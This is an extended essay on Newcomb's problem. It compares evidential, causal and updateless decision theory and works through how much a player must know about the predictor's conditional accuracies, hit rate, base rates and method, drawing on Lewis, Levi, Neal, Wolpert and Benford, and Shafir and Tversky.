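# Newcomb's problem: does knowing the one predictor you face replace statistics about possible predictors?

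## Newcomb's problem and what can be known about its predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The player knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know which forecast it made.

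| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the two-boxer gets $1,000 more, so taking both boxes looks better whatever the predictor did. Yet most people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty, while most people who take only the opaque box get $1 million.

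William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) report that he would have taken only the opaque box, because he saw no sense in fighting a God-like being. They also report that he did not insist on a perfect predictor. Benford wrote several papers with Newcomb.

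Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969, in the essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. His version differs slightly from the usual modern one. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both of his boxes were opaque, and that his player had "enormous confidence" in the predictor where later writers give a percentage. Nozick based this confidence on the predictor's record. It had often predicted the player's own choices correctly and, as far as the player knew, had never been wrong about them. It had also predicted the choices of other people in the same situation, many of them similar to the player.

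Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but that people divided almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey of the profession, in which 39.0% favoured two-boxing and 31.2% one-boxing. Most of the argument has been about which principle of choice is correct, and much less about the predictor, whom most writers describe in a sentence or two with a figure for accuracy. Whether the player can choose from that description alone, or also needs statistics of some kind, depends partly on the decision theory the player uses.

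### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good the news would be if the player learned they would perform them. The player weights each possible payoff by its probability given the act. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is good news because it is evidence that the predictor foresaw it and left a million dollars.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected causal effects, so it does not rank an act higher for a good state of affairs that the act merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacious acts with auspicious ones. In an example of Nozick's, which Schmidtz and Wright retell, Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The disease is associated with a genetic inclination towards academic life. Joe would rather be an academic,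 but reasons that if he becomes an athlete he is less likely to be Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks whole policies, each of which assigns an act to everything the player might observe. The player follows the policy that looks best from the prior, meaning the probabilities held before any observation. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The forum's reference page, *Updateless Decision Theory*, illustrates it with a threat. Alice has warned Bob that she will beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Retaliating now can only leave her worse off, so under CDT she should let it go. Under UDT she should carry out the threat if people seldom steal from those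 who carry out theirs, because the policy was worth having and she would rarely have to act on it. In the plain Newcomb problem the player sees nothing that could reveal the forecast, so a policy is a single choice. If the prior contains only this predictor, with a given accuracy, UDT and EDT lead to the same calculation. They can differ when the prior also contains other predictors.

### How accurate the predictor must be

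Let r1 be the probability that the forecast was correct given that the player one-boxes, and r2 the probability that it was correct given that the player two-boxes. These are the predictor's conditional accuracies. A one-boxer gets the million exactly when the forecast was correct, so one-boxing has an expected value of

r1 × $1,000,000.

A two-boxer always gets the visible $1,000, and gets the million as well when the forecast was wrong. Two-boxing therefore has an expected value of

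$1,000 + (1 − r2) × $1,000,000.

EDT favours one-boxing when the former is larger. Dividing by a million and rearranging gives the test:

r1 + r2 > 1.001.

Suppose a predictor ignores the player and fills the opaque box at random 70% of the time. Its r1 is 0.7 and its r2 is 0.3, and they add up to exactly 1, as they would for any other percentage. Any excess over 1 is how much the player's choice changes the probability, as the player sees it, that the box is full. One-boxing has the higher expected value only if that change is worth more than the $1,000 a one-boxer gives up. High accuracy about one-boxers is not enough, because if a predictor is right about 95% of one-boxers but only 5% of two-boxers, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000.

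When both accuracies equal R, one-boxing has the higher expected value if R > 0.5005. Neal (2026) works through the case R = 0.9 in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The test goes back to Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), which states it in terms of the average of the two accuracies. If r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, the average must exceed (1 + r)/2. This threshold is .5005 if utility is proportional to money, and somewhat higher if extra money matters less to the player the more they have. Neal notes that R must exceed 0.55 if the opaque prize is only ten times the visible one.

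Lewis concluded that a Newcomb predictor can be quite poor. Another person in the same predicament may do, such as a fellow prisoner whose choice predicts one's own slightly better than chance. Nozick had assumed that nobody would one-box at an accuracy of 0.6, whereas Neal thinks many people would. Both were guessing about psychology, but arithmetically 0.6 passes the test easily.

### Why accuracy drops out of the causal calculation

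CDT instead uses q, the player's probability, before choosing, that the opaque box contains the million. The player's choice cannot change what the predictor has already put in the boxes, so the same q applies to both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q. This calculation doesn't use the conditional accuracies r1 and r2, so CDT recommends two-boxing at every R. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because one act has a better outcome than the other in every state of the world.

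According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for taking both boxes holds even if the prediction is certain to be right, because a one-boxer sure of the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both. Lewis held the same view, however reliable the predictor. In a later essay on causal decision theory, he complained that the noncausal theory recommends "managing the news" about matters the player cannot control.

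One-boxers answer that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists accept this and say that the problem rewards irrationality. Many of them also allow that someone who expects to meet such a predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box while they can still influence the forecast. Leslie (1991) challenges the causal view differently, imagining a perfectly symmetrical universe that contains his double. He cannot cause the double to throw stones, but he can ensure that it does by firmly deciding to throw stones himself. If ensuring an outcome in this way counts as a reason to act, then showing that the player does not cause the million to be there is not enough to settle whether to one-box.

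The dominance argument requires that the player's choice have no influence on what is in the box. Timing is secondary. Lewis observed that the predictor could make its forecast during the choice or even afterwards, provided the player had no effect on it. Schmidtz and Wright show that the argument depends on this lack of influence by relabelling the columns of the payoff table "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken", after which neither act dominates. They take both boxes if they know that their choice has no bearing on the contents, and only one if they cannot rule out that it does. Given the stakes, a small doubt is enough to justify taking one box. Suppose the player gives probability c to some hidden mechanism that makes the contents match the choice, and otherwise regards the contents as fixed. Even on a causal calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once c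 exceeds one in a thousand.

Wolpert and Benford attribute the trouble to how the problem is stated. They describe two games. In the first, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the player sets the probability of each choice; the best strategy is to one-box. In the second, the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast outright, and the player chooses independently of it; the best strategy is to two-box. They prove that the two games are incompatible in general. If the predictor's accuracy is above one half given either choice, a player who randomizes between one-boxing and two-boxing cannot choose independently of the forecast.

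Neal replies that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, the problem's defining feature, and that a forecast can depend statistically on the choice without depending causally on it. This seems right, since a causal decision theorist can accept the correlation and need only deny that it matters to the choice. Wolpert and Benford's analysis is still useful because it shows that anyone who states the problem should specify which probabilities are fixed.

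### The four parts of a predictor's profile

The predictor's profile is what the player knows about its payment rule, accuracy, method and honesty. Under the standard payment rule, the predictor puts the million in the box if it forecasts one-boxing, but this doesn't cover players who decide by tossing a coin. Nozick added that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomise. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and mentions an alternative from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a player expected to one-box with probability p finds the million with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still conflict, even though the predictor may be right only half the time.

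Accuracy means the conditional accuracies r1 and r2, or R when they are equal. If we are told only that the predictor is right 90% of the time, that figure is more naturally read as a hit rate, the share of all its forecasts that were correct, whatever the players chose. Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a hit rate need not determine the conditional accuracies.

Two predictors can be equally accurate but use different methods. The philosopher J. L. Mackie considered one who always puts the million in the box and removes it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both boxes. This predictor would have a perfect record, but reaching for both boxes would cause the loss of the million, so CDT also recommends one-boxing. A predictor might instead sort players into categories, as Neal's does, or run a simulation. Lewis regarded simulation as the best predictive process, in which a replica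 of the player is put in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and even a poor likeness could have some predictive power. The method also affects whether players can work out the prediction from what they know about themselves.

Most versions of the problem assume that the predictor is honest, so the assumption is easy to overlook. On LessWrong the usual predictor is Omega, whom the forum primer *Decision Theories* introduces as a very smart and honest alien. A player who doubts Omega's word has to discount the million. Suppose the predictor follows its announced rule with probability h and otherwise leaves the box empty, regardless of the player. One-boxing then passes the evidential test only if h × (r1 + r2 − 1) exceeds 0.001. At R = 0.9 that requires h above 0.00125, or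 one chance in 800. With a million at stake, one-boxing can therefore pass the test even when the player is very suspicious, as long as the possible lie is only about whether the money is there. This result doesn't cover a predictor who might secretly pay two-boxers.

### Players, predictors and the meaning of "statistics"

Evidence about the predictor's accuracy normally comes from a population of past players whose choices it forecast. Neal requires this population to include both one-boxers and two-boxers. The test needs both numbers, and if everyone had one-boxed, there would be no direct evidence about r2.

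A predictor's good record may not apply to the person now choosing. Neal distinguishes the frequencies an outside observer would record from the probabilities the player should hold, and illustrates the difference with players who randomise. Half the players one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly, so it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. An observer finds that the predictor was right for 80% of the one-boxers and 80% of the two-boxers. But a player who knows that she has settled on a probability of 0.8 can deduce that the forecast was one-boxing. It is certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes, so for her r1 is 1, r2 is 0, and their sum is 1 instead of 1.6. Under EDT, she should now take both boxes.

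Neal therefore stipulates that nothing players know about themselves should change the probability they assign to the forecast being correct, given their choice. This assumption is easier to accept if the predictor is very accurate. A player might suspect that she is one of the unusual 10% of people for whom a 90% accurate predictor is wrong, but that suspicion is harder to sustain if the predictor is 99.99% accurate.

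A population of predictors consists of the predictors the player might have faced, each with its probability. Some might pay by the standard rule, some by the reverse of it, and some might be guessing. A tally of past players gives these proportions only if it also records which predictor each player met. The proportions matter most obviously to someone following UDT, whose prior covers situations other than the present one. The decision procedure that Dai describes has a list of possible worlds, written as programs, and considers how its output would affect each of them. It does not explicitly update on observations. It may ignore a program that its present output cannot affect, but it never has to set that program's probability to zero.

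"Statistical information" about a predictor can therefore mean its own track record or how common each kind of predictor is. A player might have ten thousand results from the predictor she faces but no idea what other predictors exist, or a reliable estimate of how common each kind is but no record for the one she faces.

A thought experiment may simply assign probabilities to its player. Neal does this when he lets players believe they know R, on evidence strong enough that they can ignore the possibility of error. He also takes up a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who asked for a fully described case and a convincing explanation of how a rational person could come to hold the conditional probabilities it needs. Two questions therefore have to be answered for every kind of predictor. The first is which of the player's probabilities must be specified before the problem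 has a definite answer. These could be the two conditional accuracies, the chance that the act influences the box, the weights on other possible predictors, or some combination. The second is what a real player could observe or learn that would justify holding those probabilities.

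## A predictor known by its success rate

Suppose the player has heard only that the predictor is almost always right. This most naturally describes a hit rate, but EDT needs the two conditional accuracies, r1 and r2. Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975, reprinted in a 1978 collection). In Neal's summary, Levi took a highly accurate predictor to be one whose overall probability of being correct is close to 1. Such a predictor may still have a low r1 or r2 if many more players choose one way than the other. Levi concluded that the solution is indeterminate.

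### The hit rate and the two accuracies

Suppose 10,000 people have played. Of these, 9,900 took one box and 100 took both, and the predictor forecast one-boxing for everyone without examining anybody. Its hit rate was 99%. But it was right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so r1 is 1 and r2 is 0, and their sum of 1 falls short of the 1.001 that EDT requires to recommend one-boxing. Every opaque box was full, so the one-boxers got $1,000,000 each and the two-boxers got $1,001,000 each. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes despite the 99% hit rate.

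A second predictor might also make 100 mistakes about the same people, but all of them about one-boxers. It would foresee every two-boxer, so its r2 would be 1. It would also foresee 9,800 of the 9,900 one-boxers, so its r1 would be about 0.99. One-boxing would then be worth about $989,900 and two-boxing $1,000. Even if a player knows the hit rate and how many people chose each way, she cannot tell which of these predictors she faces.

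If b is the share of players who one-box, the hit rate is

b × r1 + (1 − b) × r2.

Knowing the hit rate and b gives the player one equation with two unknowns. Sometimes this is enough. If players divide evenly, r1 + r2 is exactly twice the hit rate, so EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the hit rate exceeds 0.5005, however the mistakes are distributed. If players divide unevenly, let m be the share who make the more common choice. A predictor can achieve a hit rate of m by giving everyone the same forecast. If its actual hit rate H is higher than that, r1 + r2 must be at least

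1 + (H − m) / (1 − m).

In the example m is 0.99. One more correct forecast in every thousand would raise H to 0.991 and r1 + r2 to at least 1.1, because even if all 90 remaining mistakes concerned two-boxers, the predictor would have foreseen the other ten two-boxers. A hit rate should therefore be judged by how far it exceeds the score of a constant forecast.

This weakens Levi's objection in practice. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 56% of those who took one of the two sides favoured two-boxing. If real players divided in the same way, a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would be right only about 56% of the time. A predictor with a hit rate of 90% would have an r1 + r2 of at least 1.77, and EDT would recommend one-boxing. Players with money at stake could divide more unevenly than philosophers answering a survey. Levi's objection is most serious when almost everyone chooses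 the same way, or when the player has no idea how other people choose.

### When 90% of forecasts come true

The player might instead know that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so, and that 90% of those whom it expects to two-box do so. These figures look more like r1 and r2, but they are probabilities of the choice given the forecast, and EDT needs probabilities of the forecast given the choice.

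Bayes' rule converts one into the other, but it needs the base rate of forecasts. Let f be the share of forecasts that are for one-boxing. The probability that a one-boxer finds the million is then

r1 = 0.9f / [0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)],

and the probability that a two-boxer finds it is

1 − r2 = 0.1f / [0.1f + 0.9(1 − f)].

The table applies these formulas to a million players, first with 1% of forecasts for one-boxing and then with 0.01%.

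| | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of one-boxing | 10,000 | 100 |
| One-boxers | 108,000 | 100,080 |
| One-boxers who find the million | 9,000 (8.3%) | 90 (0.09%) |
| Two-boxers | 892,000 | 899,920 |
| Two-boxers who find the million | 1,000 (0.11%) | 10 (0.001%) |
| Expected value of one-boxing | $83,333 | $899 |
| Expected value of two-boxing | $2,121 | $1,011 |

EDT recommends one-boxing in the first case and two-boxing in the second, although the hit rate and the success rate of each kind of forecast are 90% in both. The predictor hardly ever forecasts one-boxing, even though about a tenth of the players do it. When f is 1%, it misses 99,000 of the 108,000 one-boxers. Its success rate is still 90%, because these misses make up only a tenth of its many two-boxing forecasts.

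EDT recommends one-boxing when f, the share of forecasts that are for one-boxing, is between roughly one in 8,900 and all but one in 8,900, and two-boxing outside that range. A player could therefore manage with a very rough idea of f. She could get one by finding out how often the opaque box had been full, without knowing what each player had chosen.

An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky depends on the same distinction. In a certain city, 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time testifies that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at about 0.8, but Bayes' rule gives 0.41. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 29 blue, of which 12 would be blue and 17 green.

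Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, separates two senses in which the witness is reliable: how often the witness says "blue" when the cab is blue, and how often the cab is blue when the witness says "blue". A court can test the first by showing the witness some cabs. The jury wants to know the second, and needs a base rate to work it out from the first.

A player in Newcomb's problem reasons in the opposite direction from the jury. The forecast corresponds to the testimony, and the choice to the colour of the cab. The jury knows the testimony and asks about the cab, whereas the player supposes that she will make a certain choice and asks what the forecast was. She needs the kind of reliability that a court can test, and she needs a base rate only if her information is of the other kind.

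Probabilities of this sort are easy to mix up, even in the literature on prediction. *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem* examines a puzzle by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher about a forecaster who may have poisoned an apple. The player can calculate each act's expected value from the chance that the forecast is correct or from the chance that the apple is poisoned, and Rescher argues that the two methods give conflicting results. But they give the same expected values if all the probabilities are conditional on the act.

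### Stipulating the accuracies

Neal answers Levi by making the conditional accuracies part of the problem. He requires the predictor to be correct with the same probability R for one-boxers and two-boxers, as judged by an outside observer with objective information such as the frequencies in past episodes. He thinks this is the natural way to understand the story because it "focuses on the skill of the Predictor", regardless of how many people choose each way. Neal makes the two accuracies equal only for simplicity, and he notes that the philosopher James Joyce allows them to differ.

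Sherry's analysis of the witness supports this. Suppose the witness correctly identifies 50% of blue cabs and 85% of green ones. If the court shows the witness cabs in the city's proportions, the overall success rate is about 80%. If it shows equal numbers of each colour, the rate drops to 67.5%. The witness's eyesight is the same in both tests, so Sherry denies that the overall rate is a genuine characteristic of the witness. The genuine characteristics are the two tendencies to respond correctly to blue cabs and to green ones. Similarly, a predictor's hit rate can change merely because a different mix of people plays.

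However, r1 and r2 can also depend on who is playing. Suppose a predictor has a test that identifies one-boxers and two-boxers with 80% accuracy, and aims for the highest possible hit rate. If players divide evenly, it should follow the test, and r1 and r2 will both be 0.8. But if 990 of every 1,000 players one-box, the test will misidentify 198 of the one-boxers and 2 of the two-boxers. Following it would produce 200 mistakes, while predicting one-boxing for everyone would produce ten. The predictor should therefore ignore its test, and r1 + r2 falls from 1.6 to 1.

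So the predictor in the first example, which forecast one-boxing for everyone, need not have been lazy. It may have had a fairly good test and a sensible aim. A player who learns r1 and r2 from one population should therefore be careful about applying them to another, even if the predictor's methods have not changed. (Whether they apply to her in particular is a further difficulty.)

Neal's stipulation settles the answer within the story. Once the player has r1 and r2, EDT gives a recommendation without information about how many people one-box, how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing, or what other predictors might have existed. The figures don't have to be exact. Neal accepts that in a realistic case the true probabilities will lie within a small margin of R. For EDT, the margin could be large. If the player believes R is 0.9 but both accuracies are really 0.501, one-boxing still has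 the higher expected value.

Stipulating these numbers does not explain how a player would learn them. The obvious way is to sort the predictor's record by choice and count how many one-boxers and how many two-boxers the predictor predicted correctly. This works well if there are plenty of both, but badly if one choice is much more common than the other, which is also when Levi's objection is strongest.

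Suppose that 990 people have one-boxed and ten have two-boxed, and that all 1,000 found the million in the opaque box. If the player knows that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone, EDT recommends taking both boxes. But if she has only the record, she must estimate r2 from ten failures. She might use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the tally. This gives 991/992 (about 0.999) for r1 and 1/12 (about 0.083) for r2. They add up to 1.082, so EDT recommends one-boxing, even though every two-boxer so far has found the million. If the proportions stayed the same and everyone kept finding the million, the record would have to grow to almost 99,000 people before the recommendation changed.

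This happens because Laplace's rule initially treats every value of r2 as equally likely. A different player might start with a 50% probability that this predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone, and otherwise reason as before. The thousand results would make her almost certain that it does, and under EDT she would take both boxes.

The two players have seen the same record of the same predictor, but they choose differently because they started with different probabilities for the kinds of predictor it might be. A longer record, or one with more two-boxers in it, would eventually lead them to agree. Until then, their beliefs about possible predictors affect their choice under EDT, even though they face only this one.

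### Wolpert and Benford's two games

According to Wolpert and Benford, supplying the missing numbers is not enough, because the story still combines their two incompatible games. They name each game after its player. Fearful expects the forecast to match whatever he chooses. In his game, r1 and r2 stay fixed, and he takes one box if they are high enough. Realist thinks she can choose independently of a forecast that already exists. In her game, q, the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, stays fixed, and she takes both boxes.

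The two games require different statistics. Fearful needs past results sorted by choice, whereas Realist can decide without even knowing what proportion of the boxes were full.

A player whose choice is uncertain cannot play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9 given either choice, and the player decides by tossing a coin. The probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is then 0.9 if she one-boxes and 0.1 if she two-boxes. If her choice were independent of the forecast, as Realist assumes, these two probabilities would be equal, which happens only if the predictor's accuracy is 0.5. This conflict doesn't arise for a player who is certain to choose a particular way, because only one of the two probabilities applies to her.

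Conversely, if the player can two-box with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, the predictor cannot be perfect. Wolpert and Benford call a game "over-played" when, as here, the players' permitted strategies can contradict one another. A description of such a game that also treats the players as independent is inconsistent.

They also claim that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant and that the stipulation of perfect prediction is a "red herring". They mean that the two games are incompatible at any accuracy above one half. Accuracy still matters to Fearful, who should take one box only if the accuracy is high enough. At 0.5003, for example, the games are incompatible, but r1 + r2 is only 1.0006 and both players should take both boxes.

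In one variant by Wolpert and Benford, the best choice does depend on a base rate. The player first picks which of the two games to play and then plays it. Fearful's game has a perfect predictor and is worth $1,000,000. Realist's is worth $1,000 plus q × $1,000,000, where q is the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, so it is worth more only if q exceeds 0.999. The player therefore has to know q, and Wolpert and Benford point out that Newcomb's problem does not specify it.

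Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, and the conditional accuracies make this objection precise. If the choice is independent of the forecast, one-boxers and two-boxers find the million equally often. Then r1 equals q and r2 equals 1 − q, so they add up to 1, as they do for a predictor that fills the box at random.

The predictor that forecast one-boxing for everyone belongs to Realist's game, with q equal to 1. Its hit rate was 99%, so a high hit rate doesn't guarantee that the player is in Fearful's game. Wolpert and Benford are therefore right that a story that gives only a hit rate is incomplete. But if the story adds that the predictor correctly predicted the choices of 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, it no longer fits Realist's game.

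This still does not make EDT and CDT agree. Suppose half the players one-box and R is 0.9. Then 45% of players one-box as forecast, 45% two-box as forecast, 5% one-box against the forecast and 5% two-box against it. These four figures fully specify how forecasts and choices are correlated. EDT assigns the same values as before, $900,000 to one-boxing and $101,000 to two-boxing. Half the opaque boxes are full, so CDT assigns $500,000 to one-boxing and $501,000 to two-boxing.

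Neal quotes Lewis on why the second calculation is legitimate. Lewis considered it essential to define utility with the player's unconditional credences about how outcomes depend on acts, not with credences conditional on the act.

Wolpert and Benford could reply that the four figures describe how people have chosen so far, while the player needs to know what would stay fixed if she chose differently. She should one-box if r1 and r2 would stay fixed, and two-box if q would. This describes the disagreement fairly, but it is the same one EDT and CDT have always had. More data of the same kind would not settle whether to hold r1 and r2 fixed or q.

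### An experiment with stated frequencies

Tversky, who worked on the cab experiment, also tested what people do when they are told the predictor's record. In a study published in 1992, he and Eldar Shafir falsely told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices and filled a box accordingly. They also said that 92% of the people who had previously taken only the uncertain box had found the prize in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both boxes. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only the uncertain box.

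Shafir and Tversky gave participants the kind of figures that EDT needs. These correspond to an r1 of 0.92 and an r2 of 0.83, so Levi's problem does not arise and the participants did not need a base rate. The difference between 92% and 17% is 75 percentage points, so EDT recommends taking one box unless the sure prize is worth more than three-quarters as much as the uncertain one.

Most participants took one box, as EDT recommends, without knowing how the program worked. This suggests that people will act on a bare statistic about a predictor if it is in the right form. The evidence is fairly weak because there were only 40 participants. The margin of error on the 65% who took one box is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true share in a similar population could be anywhere from half to four-fifths.

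It is also unclear how much the statistic influenced participants' choices. Some may have compared 92% with 17%, as EDT recommends. Others may have suspected that the computer could still change what was in the opaque box, in which case CDT could recommend one-boxing too. Neal cites the study for another possibility, that uncertainty itself inclines people to take one box. Someone might take both boxes if she knew what the opaque one contained, whatever it was, but only one if she didn't know.

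The experiment cannot show which choice was rational. A causal decision theorist and an evidential decision theorist could both accept the figures, but the first would say that 65% of the participants made a mistake and the second would say that 35% did. The lack of a real program doesn't settle their disagreement, because whether a choice was rational depends on what the participants had reason to believe. But it does mean that the study provides no evidence about whether anyone could build a predictor with such a record.

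In a further experiment, researchers could at least measure the effect of the frequencies by telling a second group that 92% of one-boxers and 92% of two-boxers had found the prize. Both EDT and CDT would then recommend taking both boxes, and any remaining one-boxing would need another explanation.

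## A predictor that sorts players into categories

The computer program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment did not exist, but Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could build a real predictor with present-day methods. It would sort players into categories and predict each player's choice from how often people in that category take one box, without needing a theory of how people think.

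Most traits differ on average between groups of people, and Neal sees no reason why the tendency to one-box should be an exception. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from everyone else in their fondness for popcorn and skill at backgammon, so they probably differ in this too. But such a broad category could contain many one-boxers and many two-boxers, so Neal's predictor combines attributes. One of its categories might consist of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four attributes and their opposites give 16 categories. An attribute can be useful even if, like height, it probably has very little effect on the choice. Shorter players are more likely to be women, and women and men might choose differently.

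### How the predictor makes its forecasts

For each category i, the predictor works with three numbers:

- wᵢ, the share of all potential players who belong to the category;
- qᵢ, the share of its members who would one-box;
- pᵢ, the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member.

(The qᵢ are rates of one-boxing. The q in the causal calculation was the probability that the opaque box is full.) The predictor measures the sizes and the rates, and then chooses the forecast probabilities. If Σ means adding up over all the categories, its conditional accuracies are

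r1 = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ

r2 = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ.

The denominator of each fraction is the share of players who make that choice, and the numerator is the share who make it and are predicted correctly. Neal's predictor looks for forecast probabilities that make r1 and r2 equal.

His main example has two categories, with w = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.05, 0.55). Out of 1,000 players, 800 are in the large category, and 40 of them one-box. The other 200 are in the small category, and 110 of them one-box. That makes 150 one-boxers and 850 two-boxers. The simplest policy is to predict whatever most members of a category do, which is two-boxing for the large category and one-boxing for the small one. The predictor then correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, so r1 is 0.733 and r2 is 0.894.

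To be equally accurate on one-boxers and two-boxers, the predictor must sometimes forecast one-boxing for people in the large category. If it does so with probability 0.139, and still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small category, it will on average correctly predict about 77.0% of each type of player. This is the highest equal accuracy it can reach with these categories.

Randomizing to make the two accuracies equal lowers the hit rate from 87% to 77%, below the 85% the predictor would score by forecasting two-boxing for everyone. It also lowers the sum r1 + r2 from 1.63 to 1.54. EDT recommends one-boxing either way, so the randomizing serves only to meet Neal's stipulation of equal accuracies.

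Following the majority can spoil the problem, though. Suppose that a tenth of the players belong to a category in which 40% one-box, and that nobody else one-boxes. A predictor that followed the majority in each category would forecast two-boxing for everyone. Its hit rate would be 96%, but r1 + r2 would be exactly 1. Neal's predictor instead forecasts one-boxing for members of the small category with probability 0.941, although most of them will take both boxes. It correctly predicts 94.1% of one-boxers and the same percentage of two-boxers.

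To measure the rates, the predictor has to deceive people by staging games they believe are real, because they may not do in a real game what they say they would do in a hypothetical one. It tells a sample of people that its accuracy is R, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and records what the sample chooses. If it couldn't achieve an accuracy of R with the resulting rates, it tries again on new people with a lower figure. Neal expects it to find a figure that it can achieve after announcing it. He concedes that this is an empirical matter, since the achievable accuracy might keep falling below the announced one until both reached 0.5.

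There could also be too many categories to manage, because 20 attributes would produce more than a million. Neal suggests a statistical model that links each attribute to the choice separately and links attributes to one another only in pairs, which reduces the number of quantities to estimate from about two million to 231.

Shafir and Tversky's data suggest how well such a predictor might do. A simple rule, applied to participants' earlier answers, would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the same 40 people's choices. But EDT recommends one-boxing whenever r1 + r2 exceeds 1.001, so a much less accurate rule would be enough.

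### How knowing the method changes the evidence

Neal's predictor gives everyone in a category the same chance of a full box, so one-boxers and two-boxers in the same category find the million equally often. The correlation between choice and forecast comes entirely from differences between categories. The table shows this for the main example, using the forecast probabilities that equalize accuracy.

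| | Large category | Small category | All players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers per 1,000 players | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers per 1,000 players | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Chance of a full box | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

In each category the two-boxers are $1,000 better off on average, but among all players the one-boxers are far better off, because most of them belong to the category whose boxes are always full. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

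Suppose a player knows the categories, which one she is in, and the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for players in that category. If she is in the large category, she assigns a probability of 0.139 to the million being in the box, whether she takes one box or both. Her r1 is 0.139 and her r2 is 0.861, which add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor's record is as good as before, but she now knows enough about how it works that her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box.

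A player who doesn't know her own category is in a different position, even if she knows all the sizes, rates and forecast probabilities. Before choosing, she gives herself a 20% chance of being in the small category. One-boxing would raise this to 73.3%, because 110 of every 150 one-boxers belong to that category. Her probability that the box is full would then be 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770, which is R. The same calculation for two-boxing gives 0.770 as the probability that the box is empty. She would get the same answer if she didn't know the sizes, rates and forecast probabilities either, because her accuracy figure is R for every combination of them that she considers possible, and so is R on average.

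People usually know their own age and height, so a predictor that keeps players from knowing their category should use something like gene variants or brain measurements. Alternatively, it could let players know their category but choose categories whose one-boxing rates they know nothing about. A player's own choice is then a small piece of evidence about how people in her category choose, and so about what the predictor forecasts for them.

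To see how strong this evidence is, Neal supposes that the player initially regards every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in each of two categories. She then learns that R is 0.7 and rules out the combinations of rates inconsistent with it. If the categories are of equal size, her probability that the forecast was correct is exactly 0.7 after either choice, because nothing distinguishes the categories and knowing which one she is in doesn't help her. If the sizes are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability is about 0.717 in the large category and 0.631 in the small one. Weighted by size, these average 0.7.

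The figures diverge further if the player has definite opinions about the categories. In Neal's most extreme case, the player is in the small category. Before hearing about the predictor's accuracy, she expected about 28% of people in the large category and about 40% of people in her own to one-box, so she already suspects that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people like her. Her r1 is 0.769 and her r2 is only 0.287.

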